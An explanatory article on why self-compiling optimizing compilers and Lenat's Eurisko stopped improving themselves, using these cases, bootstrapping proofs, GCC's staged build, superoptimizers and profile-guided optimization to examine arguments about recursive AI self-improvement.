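# Why self-optimizing compilers and Eurisko did not produce runaway self-improvement

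## What were these two cases supposed to show?

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that a machine able to improve machines could improve itself, use that improvement to make another, and so on. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether this process would accelerate or die down, and two older pieces of software often come up in the argument. One is the optimizing compiler, a common programming tool that can work on its own code. The other is Eurisko, a program that could revise its own rules, developed by the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Both improved themselves and then stopped improving. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky brought up both in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how fast an AI could improve itself.

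The question has since become practical. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents that revise their own prompts, memory, tools or internal parameters, and traces their history back through Eurisko. In the summer of 2026, Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, had said that nobody had yet achieved recursive self-improvement, but that such systems "could arrive before most institutions are prepared."

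### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good set out the classic argument for runaway self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design an even better one. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

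Salib (2026) notes in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most accounts of AI catastrophe treat self-improvement as a substantial part of the danger, though Salib thinks self-improvement is less likely than they assume.

Good's argument gives a reason to expect the chain to start, but less indication of how far it would go. Each machine might improve on the last by a smaller step, so that the series approaches a ceiling. The philosopher David Chalmers named the premise that rules this out the "proportionality thesis": an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. John von Neumann had already written that machines below a critical size can build only machines simpler than themselves, while above that size each generation can be more complex than the one before. Yampolskiy (2015), *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity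 via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, quotes the passage from a 1966 publication.

### What counts as a loop

In a self-improvement loop, a system's output changes the system that produces the next output. The loop can involve more than one program editing its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a research arrangement of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) also includes an AI that writes a successor, builds a better chip factory or earns money to buy more computer time.

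Yampolskiy reserves the word "recursive" for systems that get better at improving themselves, and knew of no working example in 2015. The proviso about capacity excludes a program that just buys more memory of the kind it already has, because the program runs better but is no better at improving itself. Yampolskiy would count a program as recursive if it engineered a faster kind of memory.

Yudkowsky explained the same difference with a story about savings in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and he spends the $500. After t years he has earned $100,500 × t instead of $100,000 × t, so his total earnings still grow linearly. A self-optimizing compiler resembles this bond, which raises his earning power only once. If he instead holds $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and reinvests 80 percent of every payment, his holding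 grows exponentially, by 4 percent a year, and reaches $100,000 × 1.04^t after t years. Yudkowsky distinguishes the two cases by imagining a windfall, which would raise the reinvestor's future income but not that of the man with one bond.

Hanson objected in the comments that growth factors can promote one another in a loop without growth ever accelerating. Yudkowsky granted that feeding a process back into itself doesn't guarantee acceleration, since such a process "can bottleneck for a billion years" if its output is flat or bounded. Whether growth accelerates therefore depends on how strong the loop is.

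### The return on reinvestment

The return on reinvestment measures that strength. It is how much further improvement one unit of improvement yields when it goes back into the work of improving. Yudkowsky took its symbol, k, from nuclear physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. In a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces. Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago started the first human-made self-sustaining chain reaction in such a pile on 2 December 1942. As Yudkowsky recounts, the team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps, and at each step the neutron level rose and then levelled off. After they pulled the rod out another twelve inches, the level kept rising. At that point k was 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28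 minutes later.

The same arithmetic applies to improvements. Suppose a first change makes a system 10 units better, and each unit yields another half unit in the next round, so k is 0.5. The following rounds add 5 units, then 2.5, then 1.25, and the total never passes 20. In general, when k is below 1, a first gain of g leads to a total gain of at most g / (1 − k). When k is exactly 1, each round adds as much as the last. When k is above 1, each round adds more than the last, and the total has no mathematical limit, although there may be a physical one.

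A loop plateaus when further rounds add little or nothing. This happens whenever k stays below a fixed number less than 1, and if k is zero, it happens after a single gain. Yudkowsky names three outcomes. A k below 1 produces an "intelligence fizzle". A k slightly above 1 produces an "intelligence combustion", in which AI speeds up growth gradually, much as new technology has always done. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. An "intelligence explosion" requires a k well above 1 and short rounds.

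k measures gains per round, so the speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. In Fermi's pile, about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without them, k would have been 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Uranium is an imperfect guide to software, and Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy. Uranium atoms all split in much the same way, so Fermi could calculate beforehand that the pile would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers. But nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so each improvement has to be a new invention, as *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), the post in which Yudkowsky first brought the pile into the debate, points out. For a program, k is therefore an average over dissimilar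 events, and it may change from one round to the next.

### Compilers and heuristics

A compiler translates source code, which programmers write in a language people can read, into machine code, the instructions a processor carries out. An optimizing compiler also rewrites the program so that it runs faster or uses less memory while still computing the same results. If a program works out the same sum a thousand times, the compiler may arrange for it to do the sum once and keep the answer. The programmer still decides what the program should compute. A compiler is also a program with its own source code, so programmers can run it on that code to get a faster compiler, a process called self-compilation.

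A heuristic is a rule of thumb of the form "if the situation looks like this, try that". In chess, one heuristic is to look at checks and captures first. Heuristics save time and usually help, but they can fail. Lenat's first well-known program, AM (the Automated Mathematician), used heuristics to search for interesting mathematical concepts. Its successor, Eurisko, also used heuristics to revise heuristics, including those used to judge what was worth pursuing, as *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes. For example, it began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". Lenat tried Eurisko on problems as different as a naval-style war game set in space and the design of computer chips.

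The two programs differ in how much of themselves they could change. An optimizing compiler can change the speed and size of its own code but must not change what that code does. Eurisko could change its own behaviour, including the rules it used to make those changes.

### How the examples entered the debate

The 2008 debate ran as a long series of blog posts, which Hanson and Yudkowsky later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI very rapidly becoming more capable by improving itself.

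Hanson opened on 12 November by arguing that conditions occasionally favour a set of tools improving one another. Such episodes "usually run out quickly", Hanson wrote, and no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. The next day Hanson added a real example. Douglas Engelbart's team, which developed the computer mouse and hypertext in the 1960s, explicitly planned to build tools that would help it build better tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, without having become radically more productive even at making tools.

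On 24 November 2008, Yudkowsky introduced the analogy of the nuclear pile and asked what a self-improving AI's "average neutron multiplication factor" would be. A day later, *Recursion, Magic* gave the compiler and Eurisko as examples of loops whose outcome people already knew. A compiler that has optimized itself runs faster but optimizes no better, so a second pass gives the same code as the first. Yudkowsky allowed for one exception, a compiler that works against a time limit and so finds a little more to optimize once it runs faster. He guessed that its gains would also die out, with this factor, k, below 1. Eurisko interested him more because it could modify even the rules that modified its rules, but it too "ran out of steam". Yudkowsky blamed a lack of insight, by which he meant abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Hanson replied that Lenat had a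 different, plausible theory of what had gone wrong.

Yudkowsky's post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, published a week later on 1 December 2008, made the general claim that the examples were meant to support. According to a summary of the post, a process that is good at developing other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" when applied to itself, and steady progress at a human pace is very unlikely. The compiler and Eurisko were the known cases of flatlining, so they could illustrate that half of the claim but could not show that any process would FOOM.

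In 2013 Yudkowsky returned to the compiler example when he considered the possibility that a program of middling ability can never reach human level on its own. He compared this to the impossibility of getting runaway self-improvement by repeatedly running an optimizing compiler on itself. By then the example was accepted without argument. Yampolskiy used it in the same way two years later, supposing a gain of perhaps 20 percent on the first pass, 3 percent on the second, and nothing after a few more. Those percentages are illustrative guesses, as were Yudkowsky's in 2008.

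### Two readings of the same facts

On one reading, the programs stopped improving because they lacked general cognition, the ability to understand and solve problems across many domains, including the design of one's own program. A compiler has no model of what its code is for, and Eurisko relied on simple rules instead of a human designer's understanding. A system that understood its own design could find improvements that neither program could, and might keep k, the average number of further improvements each improvement leads to, above 1. Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of this view.

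Others take the plateaus as a sign that self-improving systems tend to run out of easy improvements, leaving ones that are rarer, smaller or harder to find. More intelligence might delay the plateau and raise it without preventing it. Hanson suggests this view in the remark about storms of improvement. Yampolskiy makes a similar point about ordinary self-improving software, where gains become less frequent and less significant after the "low-hanging fruit" is gone, but does not extend it to software that is recursive in the full sense.

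On both readings, k is below 1 for these two programs. The readings differ on whether k depends mostly on the improver's ability or on how many improvements remain to be found. The compiler and Eurisko were limited in both respects, so either side can cite their plateaus as evidence.

An ordinary compiler plateaus after one round of self-improvement, because once it has compiled itself with its own optimizations, the next pass returns the same code. People often say the same of Eurisko, but its work did not divide into clear rounds. Some of its revised rules produced further useful revisions before the gains dwindled, and Lenat pruned its heuristics along the way. Ren and colleagues, following a judgement that Jürgen Schmidhuber made in 1987, hold that Eurisko's practical success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules. Determining when Eurisko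 plateaued, and how much of its earlier improvement was the program's own, requires looking at the historical record.

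## What happens when a compiler compiles itself?

A short proof shows why an ordinary compiler has to stop improving after one gain. It is harder to say when Eurisko stopped improving.

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, since writing a large program in machine code is tedious. The textbook chapter *Bootstrapping a compiler* compares the resulting problem to the chicken and the egg, because nobody can run the new compiler until some compiler has translated it. Programmers solve this by starting with a different compiler, which may be slow and crude. They call the procedure bootstrapping, after the impossible feat of pulling oneself up by one's own bootstraps.

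### From the old compiler to stage 3

Suppose some programmers have an old compiler that translates correctly but does not optimize. They write a new, optimizing compiler, whose source code is S. Code from the new compiler takes four-fifths as long to run as code from the old one. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

First the programmers run the old compiler on S. The result, stage 1, applies every optimization described in S to the programs it compiles. But stage 1's own machine code came from the old compiler, which optimized nothing. Stage 1 is therefore a slow program that produces fast code, and it takes 100 seconds to compile S.

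Next the programmers run stage 1 on S. After 100 seconds they have stage 2, which is compiled from the same source code as stage 1 but consists of optimized machine code. It can compile S in 80 seconds.

They then compile S with stage 2, which takes 80 seconds and produces stage 3. Stage 3 is byte-for-byte identical to stage 2, so it also takes 80 seconds to compile S, and every later build would produce the same file.

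The table adds a second program, a weather simulation, which takes 50 seconds to run when the old compiler has translated it.

| Build | Compiler that produced it | Time it needs to compile S | Running time of the weather simulation it compiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Old compiler | 100 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Stage 2 | Stage 1 | 80 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Stage 3 | Stage 2 | 80 seconds | 40 seconds |

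The first round of self-compilation saves 20 seconds and the second saves nothing, so k, the return on reinvestment, is zero. The second gain has to be exactly zero for a compiler of this kind, so Yampolskiy's guess of a small second gain does not fit it.

Even the first gain depends on how well the old compiler optimized. If it had optimized as well as the new one, stage 1 would already have needed only 80 seconds, and self-compilation would have gained nothing. If it had optimized better, stage 1 might have needed 70 seconds, and stage 2 would have been slower than stage 1. Self-compilation makes a compiler as fast as its own optimizations allow, which may be faster or slower than it was before.

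### The compiler's speed and the quality of its code

"A faster compiler" can mean a compiler that finishes its work sooner, or one whose output runs faster. The third column of the table shows the compiler's own speed, and the fourth shows the quality of the code it emits. Self-compilation improved only the compiler's own speed. The weather simulation takes 40 seconds to run whether stage 1, stage 2 or stage 3 compiles it.

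Code quality depends on which optimizations the programmers wrote into S. If S contains a method for moving a repeated calculation out of a loop, but none for spotting calculations whose results the program never uses, every build of S will move the repeated calculations and leave the unused ones in place. Stage 2 runs faster than stage 1, but it cannot add a method that is not in S.

A compiler that emits better code also produces a faster next build of itself. For the gains to continue, the extra speed would have to lead to better code. In an ordinary compiler it does not, because the compiler applies the same list of optimizations to each program and stops at the end of the list, however long that takes. The 20 seconds saved only shorten the time programmers wait.

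Any further improvement in code quality has to come from those programmers. *Bootstrapping a compiler* describes a method in which they extend the language slightly, extend the compiler to match, use the previous compiler to translate the new one, and repeat. Programmers built the first Pascal compiler this way. They can continue these rounds after the language is complete, and each round can improve the compiler, but a person has to write new source code every time. A faster compiler may help that person try more ideas in a day, which would create a weak feedback loop that depends on human work.

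### Why stage 3 must match stage 2

The proof needs a little notation. Let c(S, b) be the machine code that comes out when compiler b translates the source code S. The three builds are then:

- stage 1 = c(S, old compiler)
- stage 2 = c(S, stage 1)
- stage 3 = c(S, stage 2)

S is a complete set of instructions for turning any program p into machine code, F(p). A build of S is correct if it always emits F(p) when given p, whether that takes a second or a week.

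The old compiler translates correctly, so stage 1 is a correct build of S. When stage 1 compiles S, it outputs F(S), which is stage 2. If S describes a compiler that translates correctly, then stage 2 is also a correct build of S. Stage 2 therefore outputs F(S) when it compiles S, so stage 3 is identical to stage 2. The same reasoning applies to every later build.

Stage 2 is a fixed point of self-compilation, meaning the process maps it to itself. F(S) depends only on S, not on the old compiler. Two teams that start from different old compilers, one fast and one slow, will get the same stage 2 as long as both old compilers are correct.

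*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009), a dissertation on computer security, gives the result as a theorem that Wolfgang Goerigk stated formally in 1999. The theorem requires the old compiler to be correct, the new compiler to be correct and deterministic, every compilation to finish, and the hardware to work properly.

Determinism is the condition that matters most for self-improvement. A deterministic compiler always gives the same output for the same source code. A compiler that writes the time of day into its output breaks this condition trivially, because two builds will differ without either being better. A compiler that searches for improvements until a time limit expires, or that learns from records of earlier runs, breaks it in a way that could matter, because its speed or history can affect the code it emits. The proof rules out a second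 gain for any compiler that meets its conditions, however sophisticated the optimizations in S are.

The fixed point need not be a good compiler, or even a correct one. Niklaus Wirth, the designer of Pascal, proposed in a 1986 textbook that programmers compare the two builds to check for errors. If the builds differ, at least one condition has failed, usually because the compiler contains a mistake. But as Wheeler explains, a match does not prove that the compiler is correct, because the test covers only the language features that the compiler's own source code uses. If a compiler mistranslates the division of negative numbers, but its source code never divides a negative number, stage 2 and stage 3 will match and both will contain the mistake.

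Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave a more alarming example in a 1984 lecture. He had altered a C compiler so that it inserted a backdoor whenever it compiled the program that checks users' passwords. The compiler also recognized its own source code and reinserted both alterations whenever it compiled that code. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the source code, and they would still survive every self-compilation. The same clean source code therefore has at least two fixed points, an unaltered compiler and a corrupted one, and repeated self-compilation will never turn the corrupted compiler into the unaltered one.

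Wheeler's remedy relies on the fact that the old compiler drops out of the formula. An inspector compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated, trusted compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and the other conditions hold, the final file matches it bit for bit, even if the two compilers at the start had nothing in common. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, ranging from a small Lisp compiler to GCC, a large compiler in industrial use.

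### How GCC uses the fixed point

GCC, the GNU Compiler Collection, is free software that anyone can build from source code. On an ordinary computer, the build system compiles GCC three times by default. GCC's *Makefile Targets* explains that the build system makes stage 1 with the compiler already on the computer, which GCC's developers customarily call stage 0. It then uses stage 1 to make stage 2, and stage 2 to make stage 3. Finally, it compares stages 2 and 3, because GCC should produce the same files "regardless of how it itself was compiled."

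In the installation instructions for GCC, the developers warn that a failed comparison normally means that stage 2 has compiled GCC incorrectly, a "potentially serious bug" that the user should investigate and report. On a few systems, the comparison is meaningless because the files always look different. Where the computer's tools allow it, the default build also omits debugging information from stage 2 and includes it in stage 3. The build system strips this information out before the comparison, which therefore also checks that generating it has not changed the executable code.

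The invented example closely resembles GCC's default build. Most people who build GCC already have an older version that can optimize. Even so, according to a newer copy of the GCC instructions, the build system by default compiles stage 1 without optimization and turns optimization on for stages 2 and 3. Users can have stage 1 optimized too, which shortens the whole build, but the developers caution that this makes a faulty old compiler more likely to mistranslate stage 1. If nothing goes wrong, optimizing stage 1 changes how long stage 2 takes to build but doesn't change stage 2 itself.

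GCC also offers a four-stage build. The developers suggest it for cases in which the old compiler has mistranslated stage 1 and another round of compilation is needed to remove the error, not as a way to gain more speed. They recommend the standard three stages because these test the compiler more thoroughly and may also make it faster. Any speedup comes from stage 2, while stage 3 serves as a check. According to OSDev Wiki's *Building GCC*, a guide for people who write operating systems, the three-stage build takes three times as long as a single build.

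This routine is good evidence for the plateau. GCC's developers can rely on the comparison because the second round of self-compilation changes nothing. If the third build were regularly better than the second, the comparison would fail even for compilers that work correctly.

When developers edit GCC's source code, the build system starts again at stage 1 and carries the change through all three stages. The new source code has its own fixed point, which may be a better compiler than the previous one. GCC can keep improving from version to version in this way, but each version stops improving within a single build.

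### The first self-compiling compilers

The idea of writing a compiler in the language it compiles is nearly as old as the compiler. Corrado Böhm submitted a thesis in Zurich in 1951 that described a method for translating mathematical expressions into machine code. He wrote the compiler in the unnamed language it was meant to translate (The Shape of Code, *the first compiler was implemented in itself*, 2017). In 1958, the US Navy Electronics Laboratory introduced the language NELIAC with a compiler written partly in NELIAC.

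The best-documented early example comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where John McCarthy's group was developing the programming language Lisp. With help from David Park, Robert Brayton wrote the group's first compiler in assembly language, a readable notation for individual machine instructions. He began it in 1957 and had it running by 1960. Blair reports in *Structure of Lisp Compiler* that Klim Maling wrote another compiler in Lisp during the same years, and that the group apparently dropped it on the argument that Brayton's would obviously be faster because it was in assembly language. That argument concerned the compiler's own speed, which is the only quantity that self-compilation can raise.

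Lisp had a different advantage, which was that it made a compiler easier to change. *The Compiler in LISP*, an anonymous MIT memo from 1959, gives this as the reason for choosing Lisp over assembly language, since a compiler needs frequent and sometimes drastic changes. It also describes a plan to have one version of the compiler translate the next. Ease of change did matter for Brayton's compiler, which became hard to maintain after Brayton left the project.

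Timothy Hart and Michael Levin used Lisp to write a replacement for the first Lisp compiler around 1961, and the LISP 1.5 manual documented it in 1962. They called it the "first compiler that has ever compiled itself by being executed interpretively," meaning that an interpreter ran the compiler's source code directly, without first translating it into machine code. Olsen notes in *The First Lisp Compiler* that RUNCIBLE, an early project of the computer scientist Donald Knuth, might also have a claim to being first.

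Hart and Levin did not need an old compiler because they had the interpreter. They ran their new compiler in the interpreter and gave it its own source code to translate. The job took more than five minutes on an IBM 7090, a large computer of the era, because most of the compiler was still running in the interpreter for most of that time. A Lisp program is a collection of separate functions, and the compiler replaced each interpreted function with machine code as soon as it had translated it. The compiler therefore sped up as it compiled itself.

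The gain was far larger than the 20 percent in the invented example. Hart and Levin expected a compiled function to run about 40 times as fast as an interpreted one, and the LISP 1.5 manual gave a range of 10 to 100 times. Olsen attributes much of the difference to the interpreter, which was not especially efficient.

But the gain came only once. Like a stage 1 compiler, an interpreted compiler runs slowly but already emits the best code it can. Its first translation of itself is therefore equivalent to stage 2, and *Bootstrapping a compiler* points out that another round gains nothing, although it can still serve as a test. The MIT group punched the finished compiler onto cards in assembly language and loaded it from the cards whenever they made a new system tape, to avoid repeating the slow first run. Anyone changing the compiler had to go back to the Lisp source code.

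## Could a compiler be built that keeps improving itself?

An ordinary compiler stops improving itself after one gain because neither its speed nor its earlier runs affect the code it emits. A designer could change that by letting the compiler search for optimizations until a time limit, or by giving it records of earlier runs.

### Searching against the clock

*Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (Lopes and Regehr, 2018) explains that a compiler faces search problems that are too hard to solve exactly and has very little time for them. For example, one optimization may make another possible or block it, so the best order for applying them varies from program to program. Compiler writers settle for an order that usually gives good results.

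Suppose a compiler instead spent a fixed minute testing different versions of its own machine code and kept the fastest. In this invented model, its original speed counts as 1, and at that speed it can test 1,024 versions in a minute. Each doubling of the number of versions adds 0.1 to the speed of the best one it finds. The rule for each round is then:

speed next round = 1 + 0.1 × log2(1024 × current speed)

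The logarithm to base 2, log2, counts doublings, so log2(1024) is 10.

| Round | Versions tested in a minute | Speed of the new compiler | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2,150 | 2.107 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 2,158 | 2.1075 | 0.0005 |

The second round increases the speed, which never happens with an ordinary compiler. But it still levels off just below 2.108. The return on reinvestment, k, is 0.1 in the second round and about 0.07 after that.

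The compiler plateaus because returns to search are assumed to be logarithmic. After the first round it can test twice as many versions, which adds another 0.1 to its speed. After the second round it can test only 5 percent more, which adds almost nothing. To gain a further 0.1 it would have to test 4,096 versions, which would require a speed of 4. A programmer who raised the time limit to two minutes would gain about as much speed as the compiler gains in all the rounds after the first.

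Other assumptions give different results. Suppose the next speed is 2 × (current speed)^a, where a measures how strongly extra search improves the compiler. If a is 0.5, the speed approaches 4. If a is 0.9, it approaches 1,024. If a is 1, it doubles every round. Whether and when a searching compiler would plateau therefore depends on how hard it is to find better programs.

### Massalin's superoptimizer

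*Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026) distinguishes a superoptimizer, which searches a space of possible programs for a better one, from an ordinary compiler, which applies a fixed set of transformations. The name comes from Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987), which describes a program that looked for the shortest version of a short piece of machine code. It generated every one-instruction program, then every two-instruction program, and so on, until it found one that computed the same function as the original.

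One function used to test the superoptimizer returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. On a Motorola 68020 processor, an ordinary compiler needed nine instructions for it, clever programmers needed six, and the superoptimizer needed four. The four-instruction version doubles the number, which pushes the sign into a one-bit store called the carry flag, and builds the answer by arithmetic on that flag. It doesn't need conditional jumps, the instructions that normally choose between cases.

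The number of candidate programs grows exponentially with length, which limits the search. If there are ten choices for each instruction, there are a thousand programs of three instructions and a trillion of twelve. The first version of Massalin's superoptimizer tried to prove that each candidate was equivalent to the original. It checked about 40 programs a second and could search programs of up to three instructions in a reasonable time. Massalin then had it run each candidate on a few well-chosen inputs, since most wrong programs fail the first or second test. This raised the rate to 50,000 a second. Massalin also made it skip sequences that cannot occur in a shortest program, such as copying the same value to the same place twice. With both changes, it could search programs of up to twelve instructions in several hours.

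Testing candidates 1,250 times as fast, together with the skipping, let the superoptimizer search programs nine instructions longer. By a rough calculation, more speed alone would add little. If "several hours" means three, the superoptimizer tested about 540 million programs, roughly what you would get from twelve instructions with slightly more than five choices for each. At that rate, each extra instruction multiplies the time by more than five, and a search for a program of 20 instructions would take over a century. Doubling the superoptimizer's speed would extend its reach by less than half an instruction.

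This is close to the logarithmic assumption in the toy model, although the length of program a search can handle is different from the speed it gains. Later designers have made the search more selective, for example with random search guided by a score for each candidate, but the growth in the number of candidates remains a problem. *Prism* (2026) presents a superoptimizer for the numerical programs used in machine learning, and it still describes exhaustive search as impractical for large programs.

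A superoptimizer can also be used to optimize a compiler. In *Souper*, Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues (2017) used one, also called Souper, on Clang, the LLVM project's widely used compiler for C and C++. While compiling LLVM's own code, Souper found about 7,900 different optimizations and applied them 85,000 times. The resulting Clang was 4.4 percent smaller but about 2 percent slower. The researchers could not explain the slowdown, and earlier versions of Souper had produced a faster Clang. A first compilation with Souper often took 5 to 25 times as long as usual. Storing the results made later compilations much faster, and LLVM then took about nine minutes to compile, compared with eight without Souper.

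Lopes and Regehr propose a loop in which a superoptimizer looks for optimizations that a compiler misses, developers add these to the compiler as rules, and the process repeats. Unlike self-compilation, this loop would give the compiler more optimizations and so improve the code it emits.

The difficult step is turning a discovery into a general rule. For example, Souper can discover that three operations for isolating and flipping the last bit of a 32-bit number can be replaced with two, but that discovery covers only numbers of that width and one choice of constants. A general rule needs an exact statement of when it is valid. Developers of LLVM and of Microsoft's compiler have taken suggestions from Souper and written the optimizations by hand. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) uses language models to generalize such discoveries. Lopes and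 Regehr expect their loop to end once the compiler performs "a large fraction of expressible, profitable optimizations".

### Learning from earlier runs

Profile-guided optimization gives the compiler a profile, which is a record of how a program behaves when it runs. Pal and Kulkarni (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Empirical Observations About Profile-Guided Optimizations for Mainstream C/C++ Compilers*. The compiler first builds a version of the program with added counters. Developers run this version on typical inputs, and the counters record how often each part of the program runs. The compiler then compiles the program again using the profile. It can, for instance, place instructions that often run together next to each other, so that the processor fetches them faster.

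Clang's developers apply profile-guided optimization to Clang itself, usually collecting the profile while Clang compiles its own source code. LLVM's tutorial *Optimizing Clang* gives timings for Clang 7 on a 48-core computer. An ordinary build of Clang took 253 seconds to compile Clang. A build with profile-guided optimization and optimization across source files took 203 seconds. A tool called BOLT then used a second profile to rearrange the finished machine code, which cut the time to 180 seconds, 29 percent less than the original. BOLT left the number of instructions Clang executed almost unchanged. BOLT's gain came mostly from the processor finding the next instruction in its fast memory more often.

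Other measurements are similar. According to LLVM, users report that profile-guided optimization alone saves about 20 percent of compile time. *BOLT'ed Clang* (Yakubova and Meijer, 2025) reports a 27 percent speedup for Clang 20 on Arm processors with all of these techniques combined. Compilers seem to benefit more than most programs do. Pal and Kulkarni tested 27 small benchmark programs and found that the best-case gain averaged 8 percent with GCC and 4 percent with Clang. Some programs ran more slowly when their inputs differed from those in the profile.

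Some of Clang's gain also applies only to the kind of work recorded in its profile. BOLT cut the time Clang took to compile itself by 11 percent, but cut the time it took to compile the database program mysqld by only 7 percent. After LLVM's developers added a profile from mysqld, the reduction for mysqld rose to about 8 percent.

Even so, the loop does not continue for long. Making Clang's machine code faster does not change how often each part of Clang runs, which depends on its source code and the job. If the optimized Clang repeats the same job, counters in the same places will record the same numbers, and the next build will be the same as the last. Developers can get further only by collecting different information.

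LLVM supports one way of doing so. Developers profile Clang, rebuild it, add new counters to the rebuilt version, profile it again and combine the two profiles. A user who tried this reported in the forum thread *Speedup of clang build with PGO and BOLT on AArch64* that it gave no large extra speedup and that the result was slower than a build from a simpler, single profile. This is one person's experience, but it fits Yakubova and Meijer's finding that profiles from additional programs improved Clang 20 by less than 2 percent. As with self-compilation, a profile makes Clang faster but does not improve the code it emits.

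### A specializer that produces compilers

Applying a program to itself can do more than change its speed. In 1971 the computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura showed how it could yield a compiler. His method uses partial evaluation, which does in advance the parts of a computation that depend only on known inputs. For example, if a program raises x to the power n by repeated multiplication and n will always be 3, a partial evaluator, also called a specializer, can replace it with a program that computes x × x × x.

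Let mix be the specializer, and let mix(p, a) be the program it produces from p when p's first input is always a. Running mix(p, a) on b gives the same answer as running p on a and b. Now let int be an interpreter, a program that takes a source program s and some data and carries out s on that data. The Futamura projections are three uses of the specializer:

- mix(int, s) is a program that does what s does but no longer needs the interpreter. The specializer has compiled s.
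- mix(mix, int) is a program that takes any s and produces mix(int, s). It is a compiler.
- mix(mix, mix) is a program that takes any interpreter and produces a compiler for the same language. It is a compiler generator, usually called cogen.

The second use works because the specializer is itself a program with two inputs, so another copy of it can hold the first input fixed. The third use does the same with the specializer in place of the interpreter. Neil Jones, Peter Sestoft and Harald Søndergaard at the University of Copenhagen built a specializer that could do all this in the mid-1980s.

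Here self-application produces a new kind of tool, which self-compilation never does. But the next step, applying the compiler generator cogen to mix, only produces an exact copy of cogen. By definition, cogen(p) = mix(mix, p) for every program p, so cogen(mix) = mix(mix, mix), which is cogen.

The gains in speed come from removing the interpreter's overhead, such as rereading a line of source code each time the program reaches it. The specializer can remove this overhead only once. People also have to write the interpreter and the specializer, and a poor specializer will leave much of the overhead in every compiler it generates.

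### Why no compiler is perfect

There is no best possible compiler, because someone can always write a better one. Computer scientists call this result the full employment theorem for compiler writers. A compiler that has stopped improving may still have a lot of room for improvement.

A perfect optimizer, one that could turn any program into the shortest program with the same behaviour, cannot exist. Some programs run forever without printing anything, and the shortest of these is a single instruction that jumps back to itself. A perfect optimizer would reduce every silent, endless program to that instruction, so anyone could find out whether a silent program ever stops by optimizing it and looking at the result. But Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program can answer that question in every case.

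It follows that every correct compiler can be improved. Any such compiler leaves some program longer than it needs to be. A programmer could add a special case that recognizes this program and emits its shortest version. The new compiler would do better on that program and just as well on all others, but it would still leave some other program too long, so the same step would work again.

Massalin's superoptimizer does not contradict the theorem. It could find the shortest version of a program because it dealt only with short sequences of instructions that always finish.

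The theorem guarantees an endless supply of improvements, but they may be worthless, such as special cases for programs that nobody runs. The theorem also doesn't provide a general way to find them. A compiler that spent its idle time running a superoptimizer and storing the results might literally keep improving itself for as long as it had storage. Its own speed could still approach a ceiling, as in the toy model, because fewer and fewer of the new rules would apply to its own code.

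### How quickly people have improved compilers

Human programmers can invent new kinds of optimization, so their record gives some idea of how much improvement remains and how hard it is to find. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting suggested, partly as a joke, that advances in compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years, which is about 4 percent a year. This is called Proebsting's law, after Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 to 24 months.

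According to Scott's *On Proebsting's Law* (2001), Proebsting assumed that about 36 years of research on optimization had made a typical program four times as fast, or one doubling every 18 years. Scott tested the assumption by comparing standard benchmark programs with and without optimization. Optimization made programs that mainly use whole numbers 3.3 times as fast, and scientific programs 8.1 times as fast. Counting from 1955, Scott put the improvement at 2.8 percent a year for the first group and 4.9 percent for the second. Hardware was then improving by about 60 percent a year.

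Lopes and Regehr reject this kind of test because "unoptimized" has no objective meaning. Scott had acknowledged part of the problem, noting that one of the compilers still made some improvements with optimization turned off. Lopes and Regehr think even 4 percent a year is probably too high.

A better test compares an old compiler with a new one on the same computer. *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a blog post with the same title as Scott's report, did this for versions of LLVM released in 2010 and 2020. Code from the newer version mostly ran 10 to 20 percent faster, a gain of 1 to 2 percent a year. The test was informal and used a single graphics library, which its programmers had already tuned carefully by hand.

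The newer version also took about twice as long to compile the library with optimization turned on. If a self-improvement loop relied on the compiler's speed, improvements that slowed compilation this much could make the next round slower.

Progress is also slow partly because compiler developers have other work to do. Lopes and Regehr point out that developers must fix bugs and support new languages and processors as well as work on optimizations, so compilers could improve by more than a few percent a year if developers worked only on optimizations.

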